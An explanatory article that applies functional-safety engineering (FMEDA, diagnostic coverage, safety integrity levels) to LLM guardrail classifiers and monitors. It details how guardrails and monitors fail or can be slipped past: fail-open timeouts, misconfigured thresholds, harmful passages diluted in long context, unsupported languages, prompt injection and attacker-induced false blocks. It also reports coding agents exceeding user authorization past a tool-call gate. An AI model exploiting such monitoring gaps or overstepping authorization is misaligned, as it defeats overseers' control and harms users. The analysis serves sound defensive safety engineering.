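# Diagnostic coverage and safety integrity targets for LLM guardrail classifiers

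## What do failure rate, diagnostic coverage and safety integrity level mean?

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with automatic protective devices, such as a trip that shuts down a burner when its flame goes out or a light barrier that stops a press when a hand comes near. These devices can fail, often without anyone noticing. Engineers therefore list the ways a device can fail, estimate how often each failure happens, calculate what share of the dangerous failures the device's own checks catch, and compare the rate of undetected dangerous failures with a target. The field's main standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems in any industry. The process, railway and car industries have derived their own standards from it.

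Companies that run large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, also surround them with automatic protection. This includes guardrail classifiers, which judge a prompt, a response or a proposed action and can block it. Engineers devised failure rate, diagnostic coverage and safety integrity level for sensors, circuits and valves, and whether these terms fit guardrail classifiers depends on what they mean for that hardware.

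### Safety functions and the ways they fail

Part 4 of IEC 61508 gives the basic definitions, and ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces most of them. A safety function is a function "intended to achieve or maintain a safe state" for equipment, with respect to a specific hazardous event. A hazardous event is one that may result in harm, meaning injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. A pressure trip protects against overpressure but is not credited with protecting against fire, so any figure for how well a safety function works applies only to one named hazard.

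A demand is an event that requires the safety function to act. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to act when a demand occurs. A safe failure pushes the equipment toward its safe state when there is no demand, which interrupts production and inconveniences operators but doesn't injure anyone.

IEC 61508 also sorts failures by their origin. A random hardware failure comes from physical degradation, such as a capacitor drying out or a contact corroding. Nobody can predict exactly when a given capacitor will fail, but engineers can estimate the failure rate of a large population of capacitors, which makes probability calculations possible. The IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, a glossary entry from the drilling industry, draws the same distinction. It also counts slips by tired or inattentive staff as random, whereas the calculations below concern only hardware failures.

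ISO/IEC, using the standard's wording, describe a systematic failure as "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation will remove it. Replacing the failed unit with another of the same design does not help, because the new unit will fail in the same circumstances.

Carrone (2016), in *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*, illustrates this with the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996. The launcher carried two inertial reference units with identical hardware and software, so that one could take over from the other. The software, reused from Ariane 4, failed when converting a 64-bit number that was too large for the 16-bit format. The backup unit shut down first, and the active unit shut down for the same reason one data cycle (72 milliseconds) later. The onboard computer then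 read diagnostic output as flight data, and about 39 seconds into the flight sequence the rocket veered off its path and broke up. The second unit could protect against a random fault in the first, but not against a fault in the code they shared.

All software faults are deterministic in this way, as Carrone points out, because software does not wear out. When safety functions consisted only of hardware, engineers concentrated on random hardware failures. As software spread, according to ISO/IEC, their focus shifted to systematic failures introduced during design and development. The arithmetic that follows reflects the earlier focus and covers only random hardware failures.

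### The FMEDA worksheet

Engineers do the counting on a worksheet called a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA). It extends failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which goes back to the 1960s and which the US military standardized in the 1970s. An FMEA is largely qualitative and records how each part can fail and what would follow. The engineer William Goble and others added the rate of each failure mode and the probability that automatic diagnostics detect it. The safety consultancy exida, where those engineers now work, dates the start of this work to 1988 and the name FMEDA, which Goble chose, to 1994. The developers explained the method to the IEC 61508 committee later in the 1990s, and the committee adopted it as a way to determine failure rates and diagnostic coverage.

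An analyst fills in the sheet from left to right. The first column lists a component, and the second lists a way it can fail. The third gives the rate of that failure mode in FIT (failures in time), the number of failures per billion hours of operation. The analyst calculates this rate by multiplying the component's total failure rate by the share of its failures that take this form. The fourth column classifies the effect on the safety function as safe or dangerous. The fifth gives the share of these failures that an automatic check would detect, and the remaining columns are calculated by multiplying earlier values.

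One example is a single-channel electronic trip that keeps its output energized to hold a shutoff valve open, and lets the valve close when pressure exceeds a limit. The figures in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Component | Failure mode | Rate (FIT) | Effect | Share detected | Dangerous detected (FIT) | Dangerous undetected (FIT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | No output | 250 | Safe: valve closes | n/a | n/a | n/a |
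| Output driver | Stuck off | 150 | Safe: valve closes | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Output driver | Stuck on | 50 | Dangerous: valve stays open | 60% (test pulse) | 30 | 20 |
| Processor | Stops executing | 300 | Dangerous: output frozen | 95% (watchdog timer) | 285 | 15 |
| Memory | Corrupted value | 100 | Dangerous: wrong limit | 90% (checksum) | 90 | 10 |
| Input converter | Reads too low | 150 | Dangerous: high pressure missed | 90% (reference voltage) | 135 | 15 |
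| Total | | 1,000 | 400 safe, 600 dangerous | | 540 | 60 |

A failure rate of 1,000 FIT is one failure per million hours. At that rate, a single trip would fail about once every 114 years on average, if it lasted that long, and an operator with a thousand trips would see about nine failures a year.

The effect column depends on the application. A driver stuck off is safe here because a closed valve is the safe state, but the same fault would be dangerous on a cooling-water valve that has to open in an emergency. Since the early 2000s, analysts have first recorded what a component fault makes the product do (output stuck off, for example) and then whether that is safe or dangerous in a given plant, so that they can use one analysis for several applications.

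An FMEDA forecasts failures for many copies of known parts working in known conditions, and the forecast depends mostly on failure rates that come from outside the worksheet. exida claims realistic results only if the component database is reasonably accurate and its compilers have calibrated it against field failures. It also claims that FMEDA predictions are better than evidence from warranty returns. exida has an interest in that claim because it publishes such a database, but its reason, that return slips seldom record why a part failed, is plausible. Even with a good database, a constant failure rate holds only during a component's useful life, which may be ten years for a design with electrolytic capacitors, and comparisons with field studies have found that maintenance habits shift the rates.

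### Diagnostic coverage and safe failure fraction

Reliability engineers write a failure rate as λ (lambda). With λS for safe failures, λDD for dangerous detected ones and λDU for dangerous undetected ones, the totals of the worksheet give two ratios:

DC = λDD / (λDD + λDU)

SFF = (λS + λDD) / (λS + λDD + λDU)

Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the share of the dangerous failure rate that automatic checks detect. For the trip, DC is 540 out of 600, or 90 percent. The safe failure fraction (SFF) is the share of all failures that are safe or detected, which for the trip is 940 out of 1,000, or 94 percent.

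Diagnostic coverage weights every failure mode by how often it occurs. A plain average of the four detection shares in the table would be 84 percent, but it would give the rare stuck driver as much weight as the common processor fault. To compute DC, an analyst needs to know how often each fault occurs as well as which faults the diagnostics catch.

The three reference values for DC in IEC 61508 are 60 percent (low), 90 percent (medium) and 99 percent (high). The step from 90 to 99 percent is the hardest, although it adds only 9 percentage points. For the trip, it would mean cutting the rate of undetected dangerous failures from 60 FIT to 6.

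In *Using a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA)*, the journal paper that set out the method for programmable electronics, Goble and Brombacher (1999) concede that coverage factors vary widely and that engineers often argue about the possible range. They say that, within limits, engineers can calculate the factor if they know which component failure modes the diagnostics detect. The resulting percentage therefore depends on a list of failure modes and a judgment about each one, and it can be wrong because the list is incomplete.

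Real devices differ a great deal. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop by a cross-industry group that promotes correct use of the standard, lists failure rates for the parts of a high-pressure shutdown system. It takes the transmitter and valve rates from a data handbook by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF and the logic module rates from product certificates. The two ratios follow from the rates.

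| Device | Safe (FIT) | Dangerous detected (FIT) | Dangerous undetected (FIT) | DC | SFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure transmitter | 500 | 800 | 500 | 62% | 72% |
| Central processing unit | 1,310 | 1,280 | 4.9 | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Valve assembly | 3,900 | 400 | 2,100 | 16% | 67% |

Electronics can check themselves many times a second, but it is hard to tell whether a valve that has stood open for months would still close. Automatic checks catch only about a sixth of the valve's dangerous failures, yet its safe failure fraction (SFF) is 67 percent because most of its faults are safe. The weakness of this measure is that safe failures raise it. If a designer added parts to the electronic trip that contributed another 1,000 FIT of purely safe failures, its SFF would rise from 94 to 97 percent, but its rate of undetected dangerous failures would not change.

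The safe failure fraction is also easy to misread. Schneider Electric's *Hardware Fault Tolerance (HFT) and Safe Failure Fraction (SFF)*, a page from a product manual, defines it as the rate of safe failures divided by the total failure rate, which leaves out the dangerous failures that diagnostics detect. Taken literally, this definition would give the trip a safe failure fraction of 40 percent.

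### Hidden faults, proof tests and the probability of failure on demand

The diagnostics miss 60 FIT of dangerous faults in the trip. Such a fault remains undetected until a demand exposes it, which is too late, or until a proof test finds it. A proof test is a periodic check of the whole function for hidden faults. The device's protection therefore depends on the time between proof tests as well as on the failure rate.

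Suppose the trip works at time zero. The probability that an undetected dangerous fault has appeared by time t is 1 − e^(−λDU·t), which for small values is very nearly λDU·t. It climbs in a straight line until the next test, at time T1, and drops back to zero if the test finds every fault. The average height of that sawtooth is half its peak:

PFD ≈ λDU × T1 / 2

This is the average probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFD), which the French engineering encyclopedia Techniques de l'Ingénieur likewise defines as the mean over the interval between two tests. With a yearly proof test (8,760 hours) the trip's PFD is 0.00000006 × 4,380, or about 0.00026. The 61508 Association gives the fuller formula from Part 6 of the standard, which also counts the hours during which a known fault awaits repair. For a single channel it comes to

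PFD = λDU × (T1/2 + MRT) + λDD × MTTR

where MRT is the mean repair time and MTTR the mean time to restoration. If both are eight hours, the PFD rises only to 0.00027. Detected faults hardly matter when someone fixes them within a shift.

A PFD of 0.00026 means that the trip is out of action without anyone knowing for an average of 2.3 hours a year. This fraction of time is also the probability of failure per demand if demands arrive independently of the device's state, as pressure surges usually do.

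Without diagnostics, all 600 FIT of dangerous failures would stay hidden, and the PFD would be ten times higher, about 0.0026. Testing every two years would double the PFD. Diagnostics and more frequent testing both lower the PFD by shortening the time a fault goes unnoticed.

Proof tests also miss some faults. The 61508 Association estimates how many by comparing a test plan for an emergency shutdown valve with a list of failure modes from OREDA, a reliability database. Failure to close accounts for 32 percent of the failures, structural deficiency for 24, internal leakage for 15, delayed operation for 11 and other causes for 18. The plan includes stroking, timing and inspecting the valve but no leak test, so it covers 85 percent of the failures. The other 15 percent remain until someone restores the valve to as-new condition, so the formula for imperfect tests uses that much longer interval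 for them. If the yearly test of the electronic trip revealed only 90 percent of its hidden faults, and the owner replaced the device every ten years, its PFD would be about 0.0005, nearly double the first estimate.

The corrections add up in a complete safety function. The association's example joins three pressure transmitters, a set of logic modules and two valves. The engineer adds the PFDs of the sensors, logic and valves to get 0.00129, four fifths of it from the valves. Dividing one by this total gives a risk reduction factor of 777, which means that the function should fail on about one demand in 777. A stricter allowance for faults that strike several transmitters or input modules at once lowers the factor to 717, and also including imperfect proof tests lowers it to 295. All three factors are for the same hardware and differ only in the assumptions about testing and shared faults.

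### The four safety integrity levels

A safety integrity level (SIL) is one of four levels that IEC 61508 uses to specify how reliably a safety function must work, with SIL 4 the most stringent. A risk assessment determines the level. If dangerous overpressure would occur in a vessel once in ten years, and its owner can tolerate a rupture once in 20,000 years, the trip must reduce the risk by a factor of 2,000, which requires SIL 3. The level applies to the whole function, from sensor to valve. A single component can at most be suitable for use in a function of that level.

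Each level has two numerical targets, the PFD and the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour (PFH), which Carrone lists side by side.

| SIL | PFD (low demand) | Risk reduction factor | PFH (high demand or continuous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to <10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to <10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to <10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to <10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to <10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to <10⁻⁶ |
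| 1 | 10⁻² to <10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to <10⁻⁵ |

Which column applies depends on how often the function has to act. In low-demand mode, it has to act no more than once a year. In high-demand mode, it has to act more often than that. In continuous mode, it keeps the equipment in a safe state as part of normal operation. High-demand and continuous modes both use the hourly column.

The split depends on whether a proof test is likely to find a hidden fault before the next demand. When demands are rare, it probably will, so the PFD takes testing into account. If a light barrier has to stop a press several times an hour, the next demand comes within minutes of a failure, too soon for a proof test to help. The accident rate is then roughly the rate at which undetected dangerous faults appear, which is what PFH measures. For the trip, PFH would be 60 FIT, or 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, provided that the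 diagnostics find the other faults and bring the equipment to a safe state before the next demand.

The two columns agree at the boundary between the modes, which is one demand a year. Carrone rounds a year to 10,000 hours, so a PFD of 10⁻⁴ at that demand rate equals one failure to protect per 10⁸ hours, the hourly figure in the same row. The columns are not interchangeable at other demand rates. A PFD includes credit for faults found by proof tests, but those tests come far too late for a device that faces hundreds of demands a day.

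These definitions come from the second edition of the standard, which was published in 2010 and is still in force. IEC closed voting on the third edition of Part 2, the hardware part, on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association expects the new edition early in 2027 (*Standards Development*). The new Part 2 adds requirements on diagnostic functions. The draft of Part 4, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps low, high and continuous demand as separate entries.

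### Why a SIL 3 number can yield a SIL 2 device

The trip's PFD of 0.00026 is well within the SIL 3 range, but its maker may offer it for SIL 2 at most, because IEC 61508 also limits the level according to the hardware's structure.

That limit depends partly on hardware fault tolerance, the number of faults a system can suffer and still perform its safety function. A single channel has a tolerance of zero. The limit also depends on complexity, which the standard divides into two classes. According to PR electronics, a maker of signal-conditioning devices, Type A covers simple devices with well-defined failure modes, while Type B covers complex ones, such as anything built around a microprocessor, and so includes the trip.

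Under Route 1H, the safe failure fraction then limits the SIL a device can be used for. A single-channel Type B device needs a fraction of at least 60 percent for SIL 1, 90 percent for SIL 2 and 99 percent for SIL 3. Below 60 percent, it cannot be used at any SIL. The trip's fraction is 94 percent, so it is limited to SIL 2, while a Type A device with the same failure rates could be used up to SIL 3.

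The alternative, Route 2H, relies on field failure data instead of the safe failure fraction. According to PR electronics' table for this route, SIL 3 requires a fault tolerance of one in every mode of operation, so a single channel such as the trip can again reach at most SIL 2. In high-demand or continuous mode, SIL 2 also requires that tolerance, which limits a single channel to SIL 1.

The ceiling overrides the calculated PFD because the calculation may be incomplete or inaccurate. The PFD includes only the failure modes that the analyst thought of, at the rates that the database supplied, and an analyst is more likely to miss something in a microprocessor than in a relay. The maker can raise the ceiling by adding a second channel, or by improving the diagnostics until no more than 10 of the 1,000 FIT are both dangerous and undetected.

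Neither remedy addresses faults in the processor's program. The 1,000 FIT does not include a wrong limit in the specification or an overflow like that of Ariane 5, and two channels running the same program would share such a fault. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, cites the aviation software standard DO-178C as saying that nobody can quantify the likelihood of a software error as one does for random hardware failures. He also cites the US military standard MIL-STD-882E, which calls determining the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best". Lohn compares the safety levels of several industries by hourly failure rate as a rough guide for AI designers, but acknowledges that treating the levels simply as tolerable failure rates does the standards a disservice.

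For systematic failures, IEC 61508 therefore assigns methods to each level instead of a measured rate. In Carrone's summary, SIL 1 requires sound basic practice: a quality system, repeatable and documented processes, thorough verification and validation, and independent assessment. Each higher level adds rigor, and tables in the standard list techniques for each level. Carrone acknowledges that the choice of methods for each level is a value judgment, and that a team can follow them faithfully and still miss the target. According to Carrone, the methods give grounds for confidence, but even a team that met the target could not prove it.

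A safety function's integrity level is the lowest of the levels it achieves for failure probability, hardware structure and development process. For example, a trip with a PFD of 0.00026 and a second channel has no safety integrity level if its developers wrote the firmware without a specification.

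## How would a failure-mode worksheet for LLM safeguards look?

An FMEDA starts from a parts list, which for an LLM service is the stack of safeguards around the model. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) already includes FMEA, which lists what can go wrong with each part, in a catalog of non-probabilistic risk-management strategies for LLM-powered systems. An FMEDA worksheet also needs columns for failure rates and for the share of failures that diagnostics detect. These columns are harder to fill in for a classifier than for a capacitor, and the analyst must first decide what counts as a fault and what counts as a diagnostic.

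### The parts of a stack

In *Safeguarding Large Language Models*, Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024) recommend that developers build guardrails through a full cycle from specification to release, as standards for cars and aircraft require for safety-critical software. A large service has several guardrails, and a request reaches them in roughly the following order.

An input filter reads the prompt. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes one for Azure OpenAI, which runs both prompts and responses through classification models. These models grade hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high. If a prompt reaches a level the customer has chosen to filter, the service returns an error instead of an answer.

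The model may also refuse harmful requests. Refusal is a trained behavior, not a separate component, but it stops many of these requests before a classifier is needed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, without its monitors, scored 0.998 for safe responses to the most severe biology prompts and 0.970 for dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful applications.

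An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally while it generates text. It adds little compute because the model has to produce those numbers anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, where another probe and a separate classifier decide together. In a trial on production traffic, the system flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges, compared with 0.38 percent for its predecessor. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes Google's version, which sets two thresholds on the probe's score and sends the cases between them to a language model that uses more compute. OpenAI's system pauses the text stream when it detects a suspicious activation pattern, until another check decides whether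 the content is harmful.

An output classifier reads the response. Cunningham and colleagues use an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with its prompt, in batches, while the model is still writing. OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A second model, the "safety reasoner", is trained to apply the policy and can block the response.

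If the model works as an agent, a tool-call gate checks its proposed actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate for a coding agent. File reads and edits inside the user's project skip the classifier, but shell commands, web requests and most other actions go through it before they run. A fast first stage gives a yes or no, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first one flagged. A separate probe scans tool results, but only adds a warning to them. Users can also write fixed deny rules, which take effect before the classifier runs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, four subscription plans use the gate by default.

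Account monitoring is the slowest part. OpenAI sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review and sometimes to human reviewers, who can restrict or ban the accounts.

### Guardrail as diagnostic or guardrail as safety function

An analyst can assign the roles of the FMEDA to these parts in two ways.

In the diagnostic mapping, the model's refusal is the safety function. A harmful request is the demand, and compliance with it is the dangerous failure. The classifier is the diagnostic that detects the failure and stops the output, so diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures it catches.

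In the safety-function mapping, the guardrail is the safety function, and the model is the equipment that can produce hazardous output. A harmful prompt or response is the demand, and the guardrail fails dangerously when it lets one through. The diagnostics are checks on the guardrail: health tests that show whether it is running, seeded test prompts (known harmful examples the operator sends to see whether the guardrail stops them), and later review of conversations. Diagnostic coverage is the share of the guardrail's dangerous failures that these checks detect.

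A model's compliance with a harmful request is therefore a fault in the diagnostic mapping and a demand in the safety-function mapping. Suppose a model complies with 100 harmful requests and a classifier stops 60 of the responses. In the diagnostic mapping, the classifier's coverage is 60 percent. In the safety-function mapping, the guardrail has failed on 40 of 100 demands, and if health tests detect 4 of those failures, coverage is 10 percent. A vendor could truthfully quote either figure for the same system, so any claim about a guardrail's coverage must include the mapping used.

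The ISO/IEC technical report draws a related distinction between detection mechanisms for switching and a supervision function that keeps a system's behavior within safe limits, with a clause on each.

Neither mapping fits perfectly. In the electronic trip of the previous section, a watchdog timer can detect a stopped processor hours before the next pressure surge. In the diagnostic mapping, the fault and the demand coincide, because a model that will comply with a certain harmful request shows no sign of it until the request arrives. The classifier must then detect the fault in the time it takes to deliver the answer. The safety-function mapping is closer to IEC 61508 because a guardrail can be broken between demands, and a test can detect this. It also separates the reasons a guardrail lets something through, which the diagnostic mapping groups together as missing coverage. The worksheet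 below therefore uses the safety-function mapping.

### The worksheet

| Failure mode | Effect | What could detect it | Does a rate exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout, fails open | Dangerous: text passes unchecked | Error code on the same request | Yes, in the operator's logs |
| Timeout, fails closed | Safe for this hazard: nothing passes | Availability monitoring, within minutes | Yes, in the operator's logs |
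| Wrong version or threshold | Dangerous if too lenient; false blocks if too strict | Configuration check, seeded test prompts, shift in block rate | Only as a count of past incidents |
| Truncated context | Dangerous: the harmful part goes unread or carries too little weight | Comparing the length sent with the length checked; long test prompts | Yes, for test sets of a given length |
| Language outside training | Mostly dangerous: quality unknown | Language identification before the check | Share of traffic, yes; miss rate only with a test set in that language |
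| Policy category not covered | Dangerous: every such case passes | Comparing categories with a list of hazards; incident reports | Miss rate is 100 percent; frequency usually unknown |
| Semantic miss | Dangerous: harmful text judged harmless | A different classifier or later review | Only for a named set of cases |
| False block | Harmless case stopped | Complaints, retries, review of blocked cases | Yes, from a sample of ordinary traffic |

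The table has no column of FIT values because its rows use different units. Timeouts happen per hour or per request, configuration errors per change, and semantic misses per harmful case. An analyst can convert them all to missed demands. As an invented example, suppose a guardrail fails open and, without any checks, would be down 0.1 percent of the time, run with its filter accidentally switched off 1 percent of the time, and misjudge 5 percent of harmful cases the rest of the time. Of 1,000 harmful cases, it would miss about 1 through downtime, 10 through misconfiguration and 50 through misjudgment. Perfect health and configuration checks could prevent at most 11 of these 61 misses, a coverage of 18 percent. If those proportions are roughly right, the checks that are easiest to automate address the rows with the fewest misses.

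#### Failing open and failing closed

An unavailable guardrail fails open if traffic continues unchecked and fails closed if traffic stops. The electronic trip fails closed when it loses power because its valve shuts. Microsoft's filter fails open, so if it is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering. The response carries the ordinary success code and an error object indicating that the contents were not filtered.

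That error object is a good diagnostic because it arrives with the output it concerns, so an application can withhold the text and in effect make the filter fail closed. But an application that never reads the field has no coverage for this row. Coverage depends on both the filter and the application, so Microsoft can't state it for its customers.

A practitioner's blog post, tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too*, argues that most teams never deliberately choose whether a guardrail fails open or closed. Code that logs an error and carries on fails open, while code that turns every error into a refusal fails closed, and whoever wrote the error handling may not have thought of it as a safety decision. The post cites no survey to support "most", but its advice to choose separately for each use is sensible. Ten unfiltered minutes may be acceptable for a coding assistant whose filter mostly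 catches accidentally exposed secrets, but not for a chat service whose users include children. A backup check that uses less compute can also take over while the main one is down.

A guardrail that fails closed blocks requests when it fails, which makes the service less available. If the model and the guardrail are each up 99.9 percent of the time and fail independently, the service is up about 99.8 percent of the time. Attackers can also disrupt the service by causing false blocks. tianpan.co cites research in which attackers got Llama Guard 3, an open guardrail model from Meta, to falsely reject over 97 percent of the affected requests.

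#### Wrong version or threshold

A wrong setting is a systematic failure that affects every request until someone corrects it. Klymok (2025) reported on Microsoft's support forum that a newly configured content filter never triggered, and the agent answered test prompts covering every category. This manual seeded test found a fault that a timeout counter would have missed, because a misconfigured filter can still run normally.

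According to a post on tianpan.co, providers of hosted guardrails release new versions on their own schedule, so the share of blocked requests can jump overnight even though the operator has changed nothing. The post recommends running the new version alongside the old one and examining the cases where they disagree, which is possible only if the provider offers both.

One blatant test prompt is enough to reveal a filter that is switched off, but a slight shift in the threshold is much harder to notice because it changes the decision only for prompts that score between the old and new values. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, compared several kinds of detector for prompt injection, in which text that a model reads contains instructions meant to hijack it. No detector was best in every test setting, and results depended heavily on the threshold.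 They warn that a detector can score harmful prompts higher than harmless ones on average and still miss many harmful prompts when the threshold is set to keep false blocks rare. A worksheet row therefore has to record the threshold as well as the model version, because the same model's miss rate changes with the threshold.

#### Truncated context

In the simplest form of this failure, a guardrail reads only part of the conversation. An older edition of Microsoft's *Content filtering* documentation states that the service checks the latest user message for the four harm categories. A message that is harmful only in light of an earlier one could then pass.

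Designers sometimes remove context on purpose. Anthropic's tool-call gate receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The explanations might lead the classifier to approve a bad action, and the tool results might contain hostile instructions. Without this text, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the number of the job it is trying to cancel or made it up. But when Anthropic tested adding the text, the gate became worse at catching agents that exceed what the user authorized. Misses caused by this deliberate omission still belong in this row.

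A guardrail can also receive all the text but give the harmful part too little weight. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 guardrails on short harmful passages placed in harmless Wikipedia text. On average, the guardrails flagged 76 percent of harmful cases at about 250 words but 25 percent at about 32,000. The share of harmless cases they passed hardly changed, so an operator who monitored only false blocks would have missed the drop in detection.

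To test whether length alone caused the loss, the researchers also filled the whole input with copies of the harmful passage. Detection then fell only from 85 to 68 percent, which suggests that most of the loss comes from dilution. The drop varied widely between guardrails, from 84 to 69 percent for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard and from 86 percent to almost zero for WildGuard. Chen and colleagues recovered part of the loss by splitting long inputs into pieces and checking each one.

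At the greatest length, four of the guardrails also produced verdicts that software could not parse, in 6.5 to 39.7 percent of cases. Here too, the surrounding code may fail closed by treating an unreadable verdict as a block, or fail open by treating it as a pass. But this time the guardrail has answered promptly, so a health test would report no fault.

#### Languages and categories outside the guardrail's scope

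In the same older documentation, Microsoft lists eight languages in which it trained and tested the filters for the four harm categories. The service accepts many others, but the quality may vary and customers should do their own tests. A language identifier can detect this failure mode before the classifier runs, and the operator can then translate the text, use another model or decline. The identifier cannot measure how many harmful cases the classifier would have missed, which requires a test set in that language.

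A category missing from the filter's policy is a specification failure unless another part of the stack covers it. Microsoft's current list includes violence, hate, prompt attacks, copied text and personal data, but it has no category for fraud or malware. If nothing else in the stack handles those, the filter will pass every such request while working as designed. Test prompts drawn from the filter's own categories will not reveal the gap, so the check has to start from a list of hazards that someone else has drawn up.

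A safeguard's coverage also depends on which model and interface a request uses. Microsoft does not apply the filter to audio models such as Whisper. OpenAI runs a misalignment monitor, which checks for agents acting against their users' intentions, but not on Astra requests through its Chat Completions interface, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. The worksheet needs a separate copy for each interface, because an analyst who assumes that all products have the same safeguards will overlook these gaps.

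#### Semantic misses

A semantic miss is a wrong judgment by a classifier that is the right version, runs at the right threshold, and has read the whole text, in a familiar language and a category it covers. Anthropic's gate let through 17 percent of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, and 5.7 percent of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not authorize overwriting the project's history.

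The 17 percent is a rough figure because it comes from about nine misses among 52 cases. Neither set is a sample of the cases the gate will handle elsewhere, so this row's rate applies only to the cases someone has collected. No database records how often classifiers mistake an instruction for permission, as exida's does for how often resistors fail open-circuit across many products.

For some policies, better engineering can't bring both the row for semantic misses and the row for false blocks to zero. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model that can produce any finite string, a computable guard can block all forbidden outputs and pass all permissible ones only if an algorithm can decide whether an output violates the policy. Where no such algorithm exists, a guard that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many permissible outputs. The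 theorem gives no error rate, so a guard's mistakes could still be too rare to matter in practice.

### Why recall is not diagnostic coverage

Developers usually report a classifier's recall, the share of harmful cases that it flags. Recall has a different denominator from diagnostic coverage in the diagnostic mapping, although the two look similar because both are fractions of something harmful that a classifier caught.

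In an illustrative test of 1,000 harmful requests, the model refuses 900 and complies with 100. A classifier flags 950 of the 1,000, so its recall is 95 percent. But it flags only 60 of the 100 requests the model complied with, so its diagnostic coverage is 60 percent.

| | Model refused | Model complied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flagged | 890 | 60 | 950 |
| Classifier did not flag | 10 | 40 | 50 |
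| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The 890 flags in the first column prevent no harmful answers, because the model would have refused those requests anyway. Forty harmful answers get through. Applying the 5 percent miss rate to the 100 compliances would predict only five, but that assumes the requests the model complies with are no harder for the classifier to catch than the rest.

Recall alone gives only a wide range for coverage. If the classifier misses 50 prompts and the model complies with 100, all the misses might be among those 100 or none might be, so coverage could be anywhere from 50 to 100 percent. The range widens as the model improves and complies less often. If Astra's score of 0.998 on severe biology prompts means roughly two unsafe responses in 1,000, a classifier that misses 50 of those 1,000 prompts might catch both responses or neither, so its 95 percent recall would put no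 limits on its coverage.

Coverage can also be much higher than recall. An output classifier that flags 95 of the 100 harmful answers and no refusals has 95 percent coverage, but its recall on the 1,000 harmful requests is only 9.5 percent. Someone choosing a classifier by its recall on requests would reject it.

To measure coverage, a tester has to run the model without the classifier, have a grader pick out the harmful responses, and then run the classifier on those exchanges. In the example, the second step reduces 1,000 requests to 100 cases on which coverage can be measured. A model that complies with two requests in 1,000 would leave only two cases.

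### Detection has a deadline

A diagnostic on the trip has to act before harm occurs, within what functional safety engineers call the process safety time. A guardrail also has a process safety time, and only some parts of a stack meet it.

Anthropic's gate checks an action before it runs. Microsoft's default filter buffers streamed text and releases each chunk after checking it, so the user never sees a blocked passage. The older documentation also describes an asynchronous option, then in preview, which sends text immediately and checks it in parallel. This option guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the violation, by which time the user may have read a paragraph or two.

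OpenAI's misalignment monitor also runs alongside the agent, and OpenAI acknowledges that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. For some requests, the monitor can send an alert but can't pause anything, because the interface gives it no way to connect separate requests into one conversation. These alerts count toward diagnostic coverage only if someone who receives them acts in time.

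In the example above, 40 harmful answers got past the classifier. Suppose an overnight review finds 30 of them. Coverage is then 90 percent if the analyst counts every detection, and 60 percent if the analyst counts only those made before delivery. The lower figure is right when the harm lies in the answer itself, as with a private address or an irreversible deletion. The overnight review can still reduce later failures by leading to a ban or a better classifier. In the worksheet, it belongs with the proof tests, not the diagnostics.

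Some hazards allow more time for detection. OpenAI says it is less concerned about a single biology response that slips past one layer, because it expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. If that is right, an account ban after the third conversation could still prevent the hazardous event, and account monitoring would deserve some credit. Because the detection deadline depends on the hazard, a worksheet that covers several hazards needs a separate detection column for each.

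### The same classifier with a different mix of failures

In hardware, diagnostic coverage is weighted by failure rates that come from a component database and change slowly, whereas a guardrail's weights depend on what its users send.

The following figures are illustrative and use the diagnostic mapping. A model complies with harmful requests in three situations, and the classifier catches a different share in each.

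| Situation | Coverage | Share of failures, service A | Share of failures, service B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short request in English | 0.98 | 80% | 20% |
| Request inside a long document | 0.70 | 15% | 30% |
| Request in a rare language | 0.40 | 5% | 50% |
| Overall coverage | | 90.9% | 60.6% |

For service A, the sum is 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.15 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.909, and for service B it is 0.20 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.606. By the reference values of IEC 61508, service A has medium coverage and service B barely reaches low. The classifier has the same detection rate for each failure mode at both services, but the share of failures it misses is more than four times as large at service B.

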